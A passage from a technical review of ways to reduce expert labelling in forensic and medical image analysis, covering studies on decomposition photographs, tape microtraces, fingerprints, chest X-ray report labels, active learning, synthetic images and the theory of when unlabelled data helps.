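4. Photographs that the classifier labels with high confidence join the training set. The program groups the others, using the classifier's improved embeddings, and returns them to the expert.

The researchers repeated the loop until they had about 13,000 labelled photographs. To measure the time saved, they asked one person to label the same photographs with and without the groups.

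| Photographs | Without groups | With groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 13 min 22 s | 4 min 41 s |
| 300 | 43 min 52 s | 11 min 34 s |

Grouping the photographs cut labelling time by 65% for 150 photographs and by 74% for 300. Only one user was timed, so familiarity with the photographs could have affected the times. At the speeds measured for 150 photographs, labelling all 13,192 training photographs by hand would take about 7 hours with groups and 20 without. Plud needs even less expert time, because the classifier labels some of the photographs.

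On 5,555 test photographs from three donors, the classifier's F1 score was 79.9%, or 93.8% if the right answer only had to be among its top three guesses. The researchers used it to label the remaining 1,148,511 photographs. Some of those labels are unreliable, since only 46% of the test photographs it labelled "arm" showed an arm.

Most of Plud's ten categories are body parts, such as "head" and "foot", which take much less expertise to recognise than a stage of decay. The large saving in time therefore applies to relatively easy labels. Sorting by body part still helps experts, who can then go straight to the photographs they need.

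### Copying an outline from one day to the next

A hand may look very different after a week of decay, but its outline may barely change. In *Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation Via Label Reuse for Human Decomposition Images*, Mousavi, Yang and colleagues (2022) used this stability to train a network that outlines six body parts. For each labelled photograph, a program finds the most similar photograph of the same donor from a neighbouring day. It then repeats the search from that photograph, and stops when the similarity falls below the average so far. Each photograph it finds receives a copy of the original outline as its label.

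In a check of 1,343 pairs, 95% showed the same body parts, but the average IoU between the outlines of paired photographs was only 0.47. The training therefore gives the copied outlines less weight:

loss on a copied outline = λ × η × ordinary loss

Here η (eta) is the share of pixels for which the network produces the same output in both photographs, so a badly aligned pair gets less weight. The other factor, λ (lambda), rises towards 1 during training, because the network's early outputs are a poor measure of alignment.

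The researchers combined 1,118 labelled training photographs with 5,906 unlabelled ones. The table gives the mean IoU for ResNet and HRNet, a network that preserves more spatial detail.

| Training | ResNet | HRNet |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs only | 47.4% | 68.4% |
| Copied outlines at full weight | 54.5% | 61.4% |
| Outlines copied to random photographs, weighted | 58.5% | 69.4% |
| Outlines copied to similar photographs, weighted | 65.3% | 72.4% |

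At full weight, the copied outlines made HRNet worse than training on the labelled photographs alone. With weighting, even outlines copied to random photographs improved both networks, so part of the gain did not come from finding similar photographs. It possibly came from the extra training the networks got on the labelled photograph in each pair. Replacing ResNet with HRNet raised mean IoU by 21 points without any unlabelled photographs, more than label reuse added to either network. The study kept the number of labels fixed, so it does not show how many labels the method would save.

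Nau, Mockus and Steadman (2023), in *Stage of Decay Estimation Exploiting Exogenous and Endogenous Image Attributes*, spread stage-of-decay labels from some photographs to others, using the photographs' content and outside information. When decay was divided into four stages, this raised the best network's F1 score from 0.695 to 0.803.

### When experts disagree about the stage of decay

Forensic experts judge the stage of decay by eye, using written scales. In *Towards Automation of Human Stage of Decay Identification*, Nau, Ditto and colleagues (2024) trained networks on two of these scales, one with four stages and one with six. One expert labelled about 2,000 photographs for each combination of scale and body region. With ImageNet pretraining, the best networks reached F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.88 for the head and torso, and 0.70 to 0.76 for the limbs. They did badly on some stages, and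 on the six-stage scale the network recognised only 7% of the limb photographs in the final stage, complete skeletonisation.

The photographs came from a small sample of donors, and the researchers do not say whether they kept all of each donor's photographs in the same set, training or test. If photographs of the same body taken days apart were in both sets, the F1 scores may be higher than they would be on new bodies.

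To compare the network with experts, three of them independently rated another 300 photographs of torsos. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. If raters would agree on 40% of photographs by chance, a kappa of 0.67 means they agree on about 80%.

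| Raters | Four stages | Six stages |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 0.670 | 0.593 |
| Two experts and the network | 0.637 | 0.558 |

In the second row, the network replaced the expert who had labelled its training photographs. Average agreement fell only slightly, by about 0.03, and Nau and colleagues conclude that the network was about as reliable as an experienced examiner. The averages understate the difference a little, because three raters form three pairs and the pair of remaining experts is the same in both rows. Agreement in the other two pairs must have fallen by roughly 0.05 on average.

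Kappa also measures agreement, not accuracy, so it cannot reveal mistakes that all the raters share. The researchers plan to create a set of labels checked by several experts. They warn that their networks may do worse elsewhere, since every body decayed outdoors in the same humid, wooded part of Tennessee.

### Hairs, fibres and glass on tape

Forensic examiners press transparent tape onto clothing or a body to collect microtraces, such as fibres and skin flakes. Covering a whole body takes about a square metre of tape, which can hold several thousand traces. A specialist then searches the tape under a microscope. In *Reducing manual labour in forensic microtrace recognition with deep learning* (2026), Rijpkema, Kalisvaart and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Forensic Institute tried to automate this search by training a network to assign each pixel of a tape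 scan to fibre, hair, skin, glass, sand or background.

Most of the samples came from the laboratory's own collection of textiles, glass and sand, and the skin samples were dandruff from volunteers. Nine tapes, with a total area of 2.2 square decimetres (about a third of a sheet of A4 paper), formed the training set, and a tenth, 8 centimetres square, was the test set. A simple program drew provisional outlines around the traces and experts corrected them, which still took about 120 hours for the ten tapes. At that rate, marking the tape from one body would take more than 4,000 hours.

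The researchers also had about a square metre of scanned tape without annotations. They compared four ways of setting the initial weights of the same network, a ResNet-50, before training it on the 2.2 square decimetres of annotated tape. The self-supervised method was BYOL, which trains a network to produce similar representations of altered copies of the same image. Mean IoU here is the average over the five kinds of trace and excludes the background.

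| Pretraining | Human labels used in pretraining | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.34 |
| BYOL on unannotated tape | None | 0.49 |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.52 |
| ImageNet, then BYOL on unannotated tape | 1.3 million | 0.56 |

BYOL pretraining alone achieved about two thirds of the full improvement without any labels. ImageNet pretraining alone achieved about four fifths, and a laboratory can download an ImageNet-pretrained network for free. For a laboratory that already uses one, the square metre of unannotated tape therefore added another 0.04.

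The fourfold saving comes from a comparison at a lower accuracy. With both kinds of pretraining, the network reached 0.36 using 0.6 square decimetres of annotated tape, while the network trained from scratch needed all 2.2, or 3.7 times the area, to reach 0.34. If expert time is proportional to area, this reduces 120 hours to about 33. The result does not show how much annotation a network trained from scratch would need to reach 0.56, which could be far more than four times as much.

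Pretraining helped least when labels were fewest, unlike in most medical studies. With 0.1 square decimetres of labelled material, it raised mean IoU only from 0.14 to 0.18, probably because such a small area contains too few examples. The whole training set had only about 20 hairs, so an area that size would contain one on average. Pretraining can give hairs similar embeddings, but a single hair shows little about how much hairs differ.

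Some improvements needed neither labels nor pretraining. More than 98% of the pixels showed no trace, so the researchers cut their training images around dark areas, where traces were more likely. This raised mean IoU by about 0.10 compared with cutting the scan into a regular grid.

The choice of image changes also mattered. When the two crops for BYOL could lie up to 2 millimetres apart, the IoU for glass fell from 0.48 to 0.34, while the IoU for hair barely changed. A tiny glass fragment, like a nodule on an X-ray, can be missing from one of the crops, whereas a hair is long enough to appear in both.

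The main weakness of the study is its single test tape. Rijpkema and colleagues divided this tape into ten parts and found statistically significant differences between the four networks. But the ten parts share the same materials, preparation and scanning, so the result does not show that the ranking would hold on another tape. The researchers also did not set aside a separate validation tape, and they may have fitted some of their settings to the test tape.

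A mean IoU of 0.56 may also make the network seem less useful than it is. In one image, the network's output looked the same as the expert's, but the IoU was only 0.24 because the network had missed part of a thin fibre. The researchers report that it located nearly all the traces, although they could not count them accurately. It processes a tape in about 30 seconds, and a specialist can then examine the traces it marked.

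### Fingerprints, shoe prints and cartridge cases

Fingerprint examiners can narrow a search by first sorting prints into a few broad patterns, such as loops and whorls. Hou, Xie and colleagues (2021) did this without training labels in *An Unsupervised Deep-Learning Method for Fingerprint Classification*, using 1,000 prints from a public NIST collection of 4,000. An autoencoder turned each print into an embedding, three clustering programs sorted the embeddings into four groups, and the researchers kept only the prints on which the programs agreed.

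The unsupervised method was 97.3% accurate, compared with 92.9% for a supervised network trained on about 100,000 prints. But it rejected 63 of the 1,000 prints, and if those count as failures, its accuracy falls to 91.2%. The researchers also cropped the centre of each print by hand. Even a perfect result would only sort prints by pattern, which is much easier than matching a print to a person.

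Training a network to match fingerprints requires several prints of each finger, and public collections have few. Synthetic data can help, because the program that generates a print can also label it with the finger it represents. In *PrintsGAN* (2022), Joshua Engelsma, Steven Grosz and Anil Jain generated 525,000 prints of 35,000 imaginary fingers. A network trained only on 25,000 real prints accepted 73.4% of matching pairs at a threshold that also accepted 1 in 10,000 non-matching pairs. Training on the synthetic prints before the real ones raised this to 87.0%. The generator had learned from real prints, so it reduced the need for public data but still depended on real fingers.

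Shoe prints unusually have a large expert-labelled collection, because UK police label them as part of their normal work. Two experts independently record which of 17 shapes, such as zigzags or logos, each print contains, and a panel resolves disagreements. Budka and colleagues trained a network on 33,757 of these prints. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only if the network finds most prints with a given shape and raises few false alarms. Scores averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.96 for zigzags to 0.41 for five-sided shapes, the rarest of the 17. The researchers could not say whether the network matched the experts, because they knew of no study measuring the experts' accuracy.

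Researchers can know for certain which gun ejected a cartridge case, the metal case left after firing, if they fire the gun themselves. This gives them reliable labels. In *Deep Learning for Forensic Identification of Source*, Patten, Saunders and Puthawala (2025) trained a network on 2,967 cases from 297 guns and tested it on 144 cases from 12 other guns. Their method resembles SimCLR, but it needs labels because the matching images show different cases from the same gun.

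The network's AUC was 0.892, compared with 0.867 for an established algorithm that needs no training. The comparison is biased towards the network, because the researchers checked its test score every 20 passes through the training data and reported the highest. The older algorithm did better when few false matches were allowed, which matters most if a false match could help to convict somebody.

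The number of cases per gun also mattered. Adding 350 cases from 175 more guns made the network worse. Patten and colleagues suggest that, with only two cases from each of these guns, the network learned mainly to classify cases as different. An earlier attempt to train on 120 cases had not performed as well as the older algorithm.

### Why courts still need labelled tests

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed a method's known or potential error rate among the factors that judges may consider before admitting scientific evidence. Measuring the error rate of a human examiner or a neural network requires test cases with known answers. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded that only such tests can show that comparisons relying on an examiner's judgement are valid.

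In a well-known 2011 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, 169 fingerprint examiners compared prints whose sources the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of the comparisons between different fingers, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of those from the same finger. The researchers could not have measured these error rates in ordinary casework, because nobody would have known which answers were wrong.

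Showing that an error rate is low takes many tests. Suppose a program makes no false matches in n independent comparisons of items from different sources. A program with a true error rate e would achieve this with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives e ≈ 3/n, the highest error rate that is still reasonably plausible after such a result. To support a claim of less than 1 false match in 1,000, the program therefore needs a perfect record on about 3,000 comparisons.

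As with repeated X-rays of one patient, comparisons that reuse the same items provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons. The 144 test cartridge cases form 9,504 non-matching pairs, but they come from only 12 guns, which form 66 pairs. If two of the guns leave similar marks, a program may confuse many of their cases. In the worst case, where each pair of guns counts as a single test, a program that made no errors in the test could still plausibly have a true error rate of 4.5%.

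Unsupervised pretraining can reduce the number of labels needed for training, but it does not change this calculation. The test items must also resemble the evidence in the case, because an error rate measured on clean laboratory samples may understate the rate for smudged prints or dirty tape.

How accurate a program must be depends on how people use it. Investigators may use a face recognition match only as a lead, and an examiner can check each fibre that the microtrace network marks before reporting it. Such checks catch false alarms but not missed traces, because the examiner may never look at the parts of the tape that the network left unmarked. To find out how often the network misses traces, an expert still has to search some tapes completely.

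## Which other methods save expert labels, and how do they compare?

Several methods besides unsupervised pretraining can save expert labels. Software can extract labels from doctors' existing reports, a network can pick out the images that most need an expert's label, and cheap labels or synthetic images can replace some of the expensive ones. Written reports give the largest savings in the studies below, since developers have used them to train chest X-ray networks without asking anyone to label the training images. But radiologists wrote those reports, so the method reuses expert work that a hospital has already paid for.

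### Turning reports into labels

*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) used software to label 108,948 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. The program searched each X-ray's radiology report for the names of eight diseases, then discarded any disease that the radiologist had ruled out or was unsure about. A simple rule might apply "clear of" to only the first disease in "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", so the program analysed the grammatical links between the words in each sentence. The collection later grew to 112,120 X-rays and 14 findings, and is now called ChestX-ray14.

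Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, labelled 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital with a program that works in three steps:

1. It finds every phrase in the report's summary that refers to one of 14 observations, using a list that radiologists compiled.
2. It classifies each mention as positive, negative ("no pleural effusion") or uncertain ("cannot exclude pneumothorax").
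3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the label positive. If there is none, an uncertain mention makes the label uncertain.

On 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled, the program's F1 score was 0.97 for finding mentions, 0.95 for recognising negative ones and 0.85 for recognising uncertain ones.

Developers must then decide how to treat the uncertain labels. For atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue), counting them as positive gave a network an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.811 for counting them as negative. For consolidation, in which fluid or pus fills the air spaces, counting them as positive gave the worst result. Radiologists often write "atelectasis versus consolidation", and when a panel looked at such images, it often decided they showed atelectasis.

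Irvin and colleagues tested their final network on 500 examinations, using the majority vote of five radiologists as the correct answer. Its AUC was 0.85 for atelectasis and at least 0.9 for four other findings. For those four, the network was at least as accurate as the labels that the program extracted from the test patients' reports, even when the researchers counted every uncertain label as correct. A network can therefore outperform the kind of labels it learned from, as expected if many of the labelling mistakes are random.

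### How often report labels are wrong

Wang, Peng and colleagues checked their labels against reports from another collection. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner looked at the X-rays themselves, 50 for each label in ChestX-ray14, and accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the finding. The table compares the share of positive labels that were right in each check.

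| Label | Checked against reports | Checked against images |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% |
| Atelectasis | 99% | 80% |
| Nodule | 96% | 76% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 93% | 74% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% |

With 50 images per label, the figures in the last column have a standard error of about 4 to 7 percentage points. The least accurate label was emphysema, a lung disease, which was correct only 14% of the time. Most of the X-rays with that label instead showed subcutaneous emphysema, air under the skin.

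Even the 90% for pneumothorax is less reassuring than it looks, because in 80% of the X-rays with this label, the patient already had a chest drain, which is the treatment. A network could score well by detecting the drain and still miss pneumothorax in patients who do not yet have one.

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to check 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection labelled with the same program. Each radiologist agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels. The sample had equal numbers of six labels, including rare and difficult ones such as pneumonia, so these figures don't give the overall error rates.

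Rafferty and Rajan mostly blame the software for the wrong labels. At least one radiologist disputed the label of 70 CheXpert images, and in 64 of these cases the original report supported the radiologist. Oakden-Rayner puts more weight on the reports, which are often incomplete. A radiologist may write only "no change compared to previous", or leave out a finding that does not matter to the doctor who requested the X-ray.

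Better software would correct the first problem but not the second. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) had a radiologist, rather than software, label the summaries of the 500 CheXpert test reports. They compared these labels with the majority vote of the five radiologists who had seen only the images. Average agreement (kappa) was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they counted uncertain labels. In 101 cases, the majority saw an enlarged heart but the report label was negative. Radiologists in intensive care often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed.

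In another 65 cases, the report mentioned fluid around the lungs but most of the five radiologists did not see it. Whoever wrote the report could compare the X-ray with earlier ones and notice a trace of remaining fluid, while the five radiologists had only a single image. The report may be the better label in such cases, although a network trained on single images may not be able to learn it.

Some of the disagreement arises because the images are hard to interpret. A majority of the five radiologists found atelectasis in 153 of the 500 examinations, but all five agreed on that finding in only 32, according to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026).

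Jain and colleagues partly corrected for the gap between reports and images by training a language network to predict, from a report, what an image network had detected in the X-ray. The language network's labels matched the image readers' labels better than a radiologist's labels from the report did, by 0.12 to 0.21 in average F1 score.

### CheXzero learns from the reports directly

In *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) avoided extracting labels. They trained CheXzero on the 377,110 X-rays in MIMIC-CXR and their reports, starting from CLIP, a network that OpenAI had pretrained on web images and captions. One part of the network turns an X-ray into an embedding, and another does the same for the summary of a report. Training resembles SimCLR's, except that the match for an X-ray is its own report and the non-matches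 are the other reports in the batch.

To detect fluid, the program compares the X-ray's embedding with those of two phrases, "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion". If the similarity scores are 2 and 1, then

probability of fluid = e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73

The developer can test for another disease by changing the phrases, with no further training.

On the 500 CheXpert test examinations, CheXzero's average AUC for five findings was 0.889, compared with 0.931 for the best supervised network. Its average F1 score was 0.606, compared with 0.619 for three radiologists, but this difference was not statistically significant. CheXzero was less reliable on a wider range of findings. On 39,053 X-rays from Spain, its AUC was at least 0.9 for 6 of 57 findings, but below 0.7 for 19.

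Tiu and colleagues call the method self-supervised and say it uses no labels. No one labelled the training images for this purpose, but radiologists had written reports on the 227,835 examinations they came from. At two minutes per report, that is about 7,600 hours of expert work. The developers also tested the network throughout training on 200 examinations that three radiologists had labelled, then averaged the outputs of the ten best versions. The best single version had an AUC of 0.878.

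A hospital with a large archive of reports can use this method with little extra work from experts. It does not help a forensic laboratory whose tape scans have no written descriptions, and it works poorly for findings that radiologists rarely mention.

### Active learning on kidney scans

In active learning, a network is trained on a few labelled images and then used to select the next ones for the expert. Plud, the system for photographs of decaying bodies, uses a similar loop. Akter, Al Farid and colleagues (2026), in *When uncertainty guides learning*, tested active learning on CT slices of kidneys, which they sorted into normal, cyst, stone and tumour. They selected images by entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probabilities p over the four classes:

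entropy = −sum over classes of p × log₂(p)

Probabilities of 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.36, and four equal probabilities give the maximum of 2. The researchers began with 200 labelled slices and a network pretrained on ImageNet. Six times, they added the labels of the 300 remaining slices with the highest entropy and trained the network further, which brought the total to 2,000 labelled slices. After the first 200 labels, the network recognised only 35% of the stones, and 227 of the next 300 slices added showed stones.

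| Training | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, all labels | 8,716 | 98.45% |
| FixMatch | 2,179 | 97.80% |
| Random choice | 2,000 | 99.37% |
| Active learning | 2,000 | 99.71% |

The 2,000 labels are 22.9% of the training set, so Akter and colleagues report a saving of 77.1%. But randomly chosen slices scored only 0.34 percentage points lower, a difference of about six of the 1,865 test slices, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.147). Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from the task needing few labels.

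The other two rows are weak comparisons. More labels should not make the same network worse, so the version trained on all 8,716 was probably trained less well. FixMatch also did worse than ordinary training on fewer labels, which suggests that its settings were poorly suited to the task.

Akter and colleagues report a much larger advantage at 500 labels, with 93.1% accuracy for active learning and about 55% for random choice. But the 55% is doubtful, because in the one run they describe in detail, the network had already reached 61% with its first 200 labels, and another 300 random labels should have raised that figure.

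Slices from one patient could also be in both the training set and the test set. Neighbouring CT slices look almost the same, so a network can do well on a test slice because it has trained on the one next to it. The public collection does not identify patients, so the researchers used file names to try to keep related slices together. They acknowledge that this was only approximate and that their accuracy may be inflated.

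The saving also leaves out the 1,865 labels used for validation and the 1,865 used for testing. With these included, the study used labels for 5,730 of the 12,446 slices, or 46%.

More generally, active learning finds images for which the network's predictions are uncertain but misses those that the network gets wrong with high confidence, so an expert may never correct those mistakes. Experts may also disagree on the images with the highest entropy, so each label can take longer and be less reliable.

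### Coarse labels for surgical video

Experts can label a video of an operation by its phases, which are broad stages, or by its steps, which are shorter actions that take more work to mark. In *Weakly supervised pre-training for surgical step recognition*, Kamabattula, Chen and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested whether phase labels could replace some step labels. The researchers work for Intuitive Surgical, which makes surgical robots. They trained a network pretrained on ImageNet to recognise phases, then fine-tuned it on step labels for a quarter of the training videos.

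They also tried unsupervised pretraining, which needs no human labels. They divided each video into ten equal parts and trained the network to recognise which part a frame came from. The table shows how many points each kind of pretraining added to the F1 score for steps, compared with ImageNet pretraining alone. The last column shows the gain from labelling the steps in all the training videos instead.

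| Operation | Videos with step labels | Time | Phases | All step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach reduction | 17 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 9.0 |
| Removal of the womb | 26 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| Removal of the gallbladder | 66 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 11.6 |

With equal numbers of step labels, pretraining on phases helped two to five times as much as pretraining on time. All three results were statistically significant for phases, but only the gallbladder result was for time. Once half or more of the videos had step labels, no kind of pretraining gave a statistically significant gain.

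Kamabattula and colleagues estimate that matching the best pretraining would take step labels for another 30 to 60 videos, depending on the operation, and 36 for stomach reduction. But of the 68 training videos for stomach reduction, 51 had no step labels and would need someone to mark their phases. Pretraining on phases therefore saves time only if marking a video's phases takes less than about 70% as long as marking its steps (36/51).

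The study did not measure how long either task takes. It derived its phase labels from the existing step labels, using a fixed list that assigns each step to a phase. Phases marked quickly by hand would contain other mistakes, so the saving in practice could be smaller.

### Synthetic images

A generator trained on X-rays and their reports can produce a new X-ray from a phrase such as "large pleural effusion on the left", and the phrase then serves as the label. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review, describes how researchers mix such images with real ones, especially to get more examples of rare findings.

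In 2018, Maayan Frid-Adar and colleagues ran an early test of adding synthetic images to a small training set. They trained a network to distinguish three kinds of liver lesion, using CT images of 182 lesions. When they added only altered copies of the real images, the network recognised an average of 78.6% of the lesions of each kind. Adding synthetic images as well raised this to 85.7%, a difference of about 13 lesions.

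*RoentGen* (2022), by Pierre Chambon and colleagues, tested synthetic chest X-rays both as an addition to real ones and as a replacement for them. They adapted a general image generator to chest X-rays and used its output to train a classifier. Compared with training on the real images alone, performance improved by 5% with real and synthetic images together, and by 3% with a larger set of synthetic images only. Synthetic images could therefore replace real ones in training the classifier, but the developers still needed the real collection because the generator had learned from real X-rays and the text of their reports.

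Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, conclude that synthetic medical data comes close to real data only for some types of image and some tasks. They also warn of model collapse, in which generators lose quality when they are trained repeatedly on the output of earlier generators. Someone also has to check that the images match their labels, and Jiao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation*, note that researchers have no agreed, inexpensive way to evaluate generated medical images. Synthetic images save much less expert work if a radiologist has to inspect each one.

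### General-purpose models with no task labels

A hospital can also ask a general-purpose model, trained on text and images on many subjects, whether an X-ray shows fluid. The hospital then needs labels only to test the model. Images from public collections are a poor choice for the test, because the model may have been trained on them.

*Radiology's Last Exam*, published in September 2025, tested radiologists and AI models on 50 difficult cases from several types of scan. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% of them correctly and trainees 45%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%. In November 2025 the same group reported 51% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, more than the trainees. Both models are now at least about a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Because the cases were chosen to be hard, a model that fails on many of them may still detect fluid reliably.

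Whether such a model saves expert labels depends on how many the hospital already has. BiomedCLIP's labels, for example, helped only when expert labels were few. A more accurate model would still help as the hospital collected more. A developer can check whether a model is still useful with Xu and colleagues' rule, by comparing the model with a network trained on the hospital's own labels.

### Reports and unlabelled images at an equal budget

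Tiu and colleagues list chest X-ray results that allow a more direct comparison with unsupervised learning. MoCo-CXR learns from X-rays alone, by matching altered copies of the same image. ConVIRT learns by matching X-rays with sentences from their reports. Both then use some of CheXpert's training labels (1% is about 2,200 labels). The table shows each method's average AUC for the same five findings.

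| Pretraining | 1% of labels | 10% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays only (MoCo-CXR) | 0.802 | 0.850 | 0.884 |
| X-rays and reports (ConVIRT) | 0.870 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| ConVIRT with another network design | 0.725 | 0.809 | 0.856 |

ConVIRT did better with 1% of the labels than MoCo-CXR did with 10%, so the reports appear to have saved more than 20,000 labels. ConVIRT had no advantage when all the labels were available. The comparison calls for caution because changing the network's design lowered ConVIRT's AUC at 1% by 0.145 (last row), about twice its lead over MoCo-CXR.

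Irvin and colleagues' program also extracted CheXpert's training labels from reports, so MoCo-CXR's fine-tuning and the supervised networks that scored above CheXzero depended on radiologists' reports. The table compares ways of using reports, and it does not show how well 2,200 labels made by radiologists looking at the images would have worked.

None of these studies compares learning from reports, active learning and unsupervised pretraining on the same images with the same number of expert labels. Their percentages cannot be used to rank the methods, because the share of labels saved depends heavily on the task. A hospital could combine the methods, for example by pretraining a model on its X-rays and reports and then using active learning to choose which images its radiologists should check.

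## When can unlabelled data help in principle, and when can it not?

Unlabelled images show which images are common and which are rare, but not how to label them. More unlabelled data gives a better estimate of P(x), the distribution of the inputs x, but a network that detects disease has to learn P(y | x), the probability of the label y given an input. Unlabelled images can therefore replace labels only if P(x) is related to P(y | x), and using them requires an assumption about that relationship.

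### Two groups and a few labels

Suppose a program turns each X-ray in an archive into two numbers and plots it as a point on a chart. The points form a left group and a right group with a wide gap between them. All the X-rays in the right group show fluid around the lungs, and none in the left group do.

The program can find the two groups without any labels, and needs labels only to name them. Suppose an assistant labels three X-rays from each group and gets each one wrong one time in ten. The majority is wrong if two or three of the labels are wrong, which has the probability

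3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So the program misnames a group 2.8% of the time.

| Labels per group | Chance of misnaming the group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% |
| 7 | 0.27% |

Going from one label to seven makes this mistake 37 times rarer. On an ordinary learning curve with b = 0.3, the same reduction would take more than 100,000 times as many labels.

Now suppose the hospital asks whether the heart is enlarged, and on the chart this depends only on a point's height. Both groups have points at every height, with no gap, and half the hearts in each group are enlarged. Naming the groups is now useless, because either name would be wrong for half of a group's X-rays. The program has to find the height at which a heart counts as enlarged, and more unlabelled X-rays would show the two groups more clearly but not where that height is.

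The cluster assumption is that images in the same group share a label. A closely related version is that the boundary between two classes runs through a region with few images. The images in this archive satisfy the assumption for fluid but not for heart size, so nobody can check it from the images alone.

### Castelli and Cover on naming known groups

In two papers from 1995 and 1996, Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover worked out how much labels are worth when the groups are known. They assumed that there are two groups, that each contains one class, and that the program knows the shape of each group but not which class it is. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, restate the result. Leaving out constants, the error above that of the best possible classifier shrinks like

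1/u + e^(−D × l)

where u is the number of unlabelled examples, l is the number of labelled ones, and D is larger the less the groups overlap. For two equally large groups shaped like bell curves, D = d²/8, where d is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. If d = 4, each new label multiplies the second term by 0.14. If d = 1, it multiplies it by 0.88, so naming the groups takes many more labels.

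Castelli and Cover's result is often summed up as labels being exponentially more valuable than unlabelled examples. With d = 4, five labels reduce the second term to e^(−10), and making the first term as small would take about 22,000 unlabelled examples. This helps a hospital that has a large archive of scans but little radiologist time to label them.

Naming more groups takes more labels. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) shows that K equally common groups need on the order of K × ln(K) randomly chosen labels. Many of these labels fall in groups that already have one, just as someone collecting a set of picture cards keeps getting duplicates while waiting for the last few. Getting at least one label in every group takes 3 random labels on average for two groups, 29 for ten and about 7,500 for a thousand. If the groups are already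 known, a program can avoid the duplicates by having an expert label one image from each, much as Plud does with photographs of decaying bodies.

Real classes rarely match the groups exactly. Sinha and Belkin found that when the assumed shapes are slightly wrong, the error still falls exponentially at first as labels are added, but only to a level set by the mismatch. After that, more labels help only if the program stops relying on the assumed shapes, and then at the ordinary slow rate, with four times as many needed to halve the remaining excess error. More unlabelled data does not remove the mismatch. Dercksen and colleagues' autoencoder for prostate slides showed a similar pattern, improving quickly up to about 1,000 labels and hardly at all after that.

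### What remains without assumptions about the labels

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, asked how much unlabelled data can reduce the need for labels if nothing connects it to them. They gave the program P(x) exactly, as if it had unlimited unlabelled data, so the limits they found do not come from having too few unlabelled images.

One of their cases resembles the question about heart size. Each X-ray is represented by one number, the size of the heart, and hearts above an unknown cut-off count as enlarged. All the labels are correct. A supervised program can put the cut-off at the largest normal heart among its labelled examples. A program that is also given the frequency of each heart size can do better. It can take the gap between the largest normal heart and the smallest enlarged one among its labelled examples, and put the cut-off where half of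 the X-rays in that gap fall on each side. To be 95% sure of an error below 1%, the supervised program needs at most about 300 labels and the second program at most about 185. The ratio between the two numbers approaches 2 as the required confidence rises, and Ben-David and colleagues prove that no use of unlabelled data can improve on this by more than a negligible amount.

The proof stretches the scale of heart sizes wherever X-rays crowd together, until they are evenly spread, and the cut-off moves with the scale. Two clear humps in the distribution therefore make the problem no easier than a flat distribution would, unless somebody knows that the cut-off lies between the humps.

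Ben-David and colleagues also show that the cluster assumption can lead to a poor cut-off even when the data comes from two groups with one class each. Suppose healthy patients' test scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while sick patients' scores follow one with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. If the two groups are equally large, the best cut-off is 1.66, which misclassifies 8.5% of patients. The cluster assumption puts the cut-off where scores are rarest between the two peaks, at about 2.36, which misclassifies 10.8%. (The paper gives 0.17 and 0.21, apparently because it adds the two groups' error rates instead of averaging them.) With other distributions, putting the cut-off where scores are rarest can double the error.

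The factor of 2 applies to a single cut-off. For several intervals on a line, Ben-David and colleagues proved that the saving is at most a constant factor, and they conjectured that every learning problem has such a constant. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) replied in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* that the saving can be much larger for some problems and that no single limit covers them all. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, calculated the saving for one family of problems.

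In an example from Golovnev and colleagues, each patient has n yes-or-no test results, and the label is a copy of an unknown one of them. Suppose unlabelled records show that one test is positive for half the patients and every other test for only 1%. The program then has only two rules to consider: copy the common test, or always answer "no", which is right 99% of the time if the label copies a rare test. A few labels are enough to choose between them, however large n is. Without the unlabelled records, the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of n, so squaring n only doubles it. Golovnev and colleagues also prove that the saving disappears if every possible way of labelling the inputs is allowed, because one patient's label then carries no information about another's.

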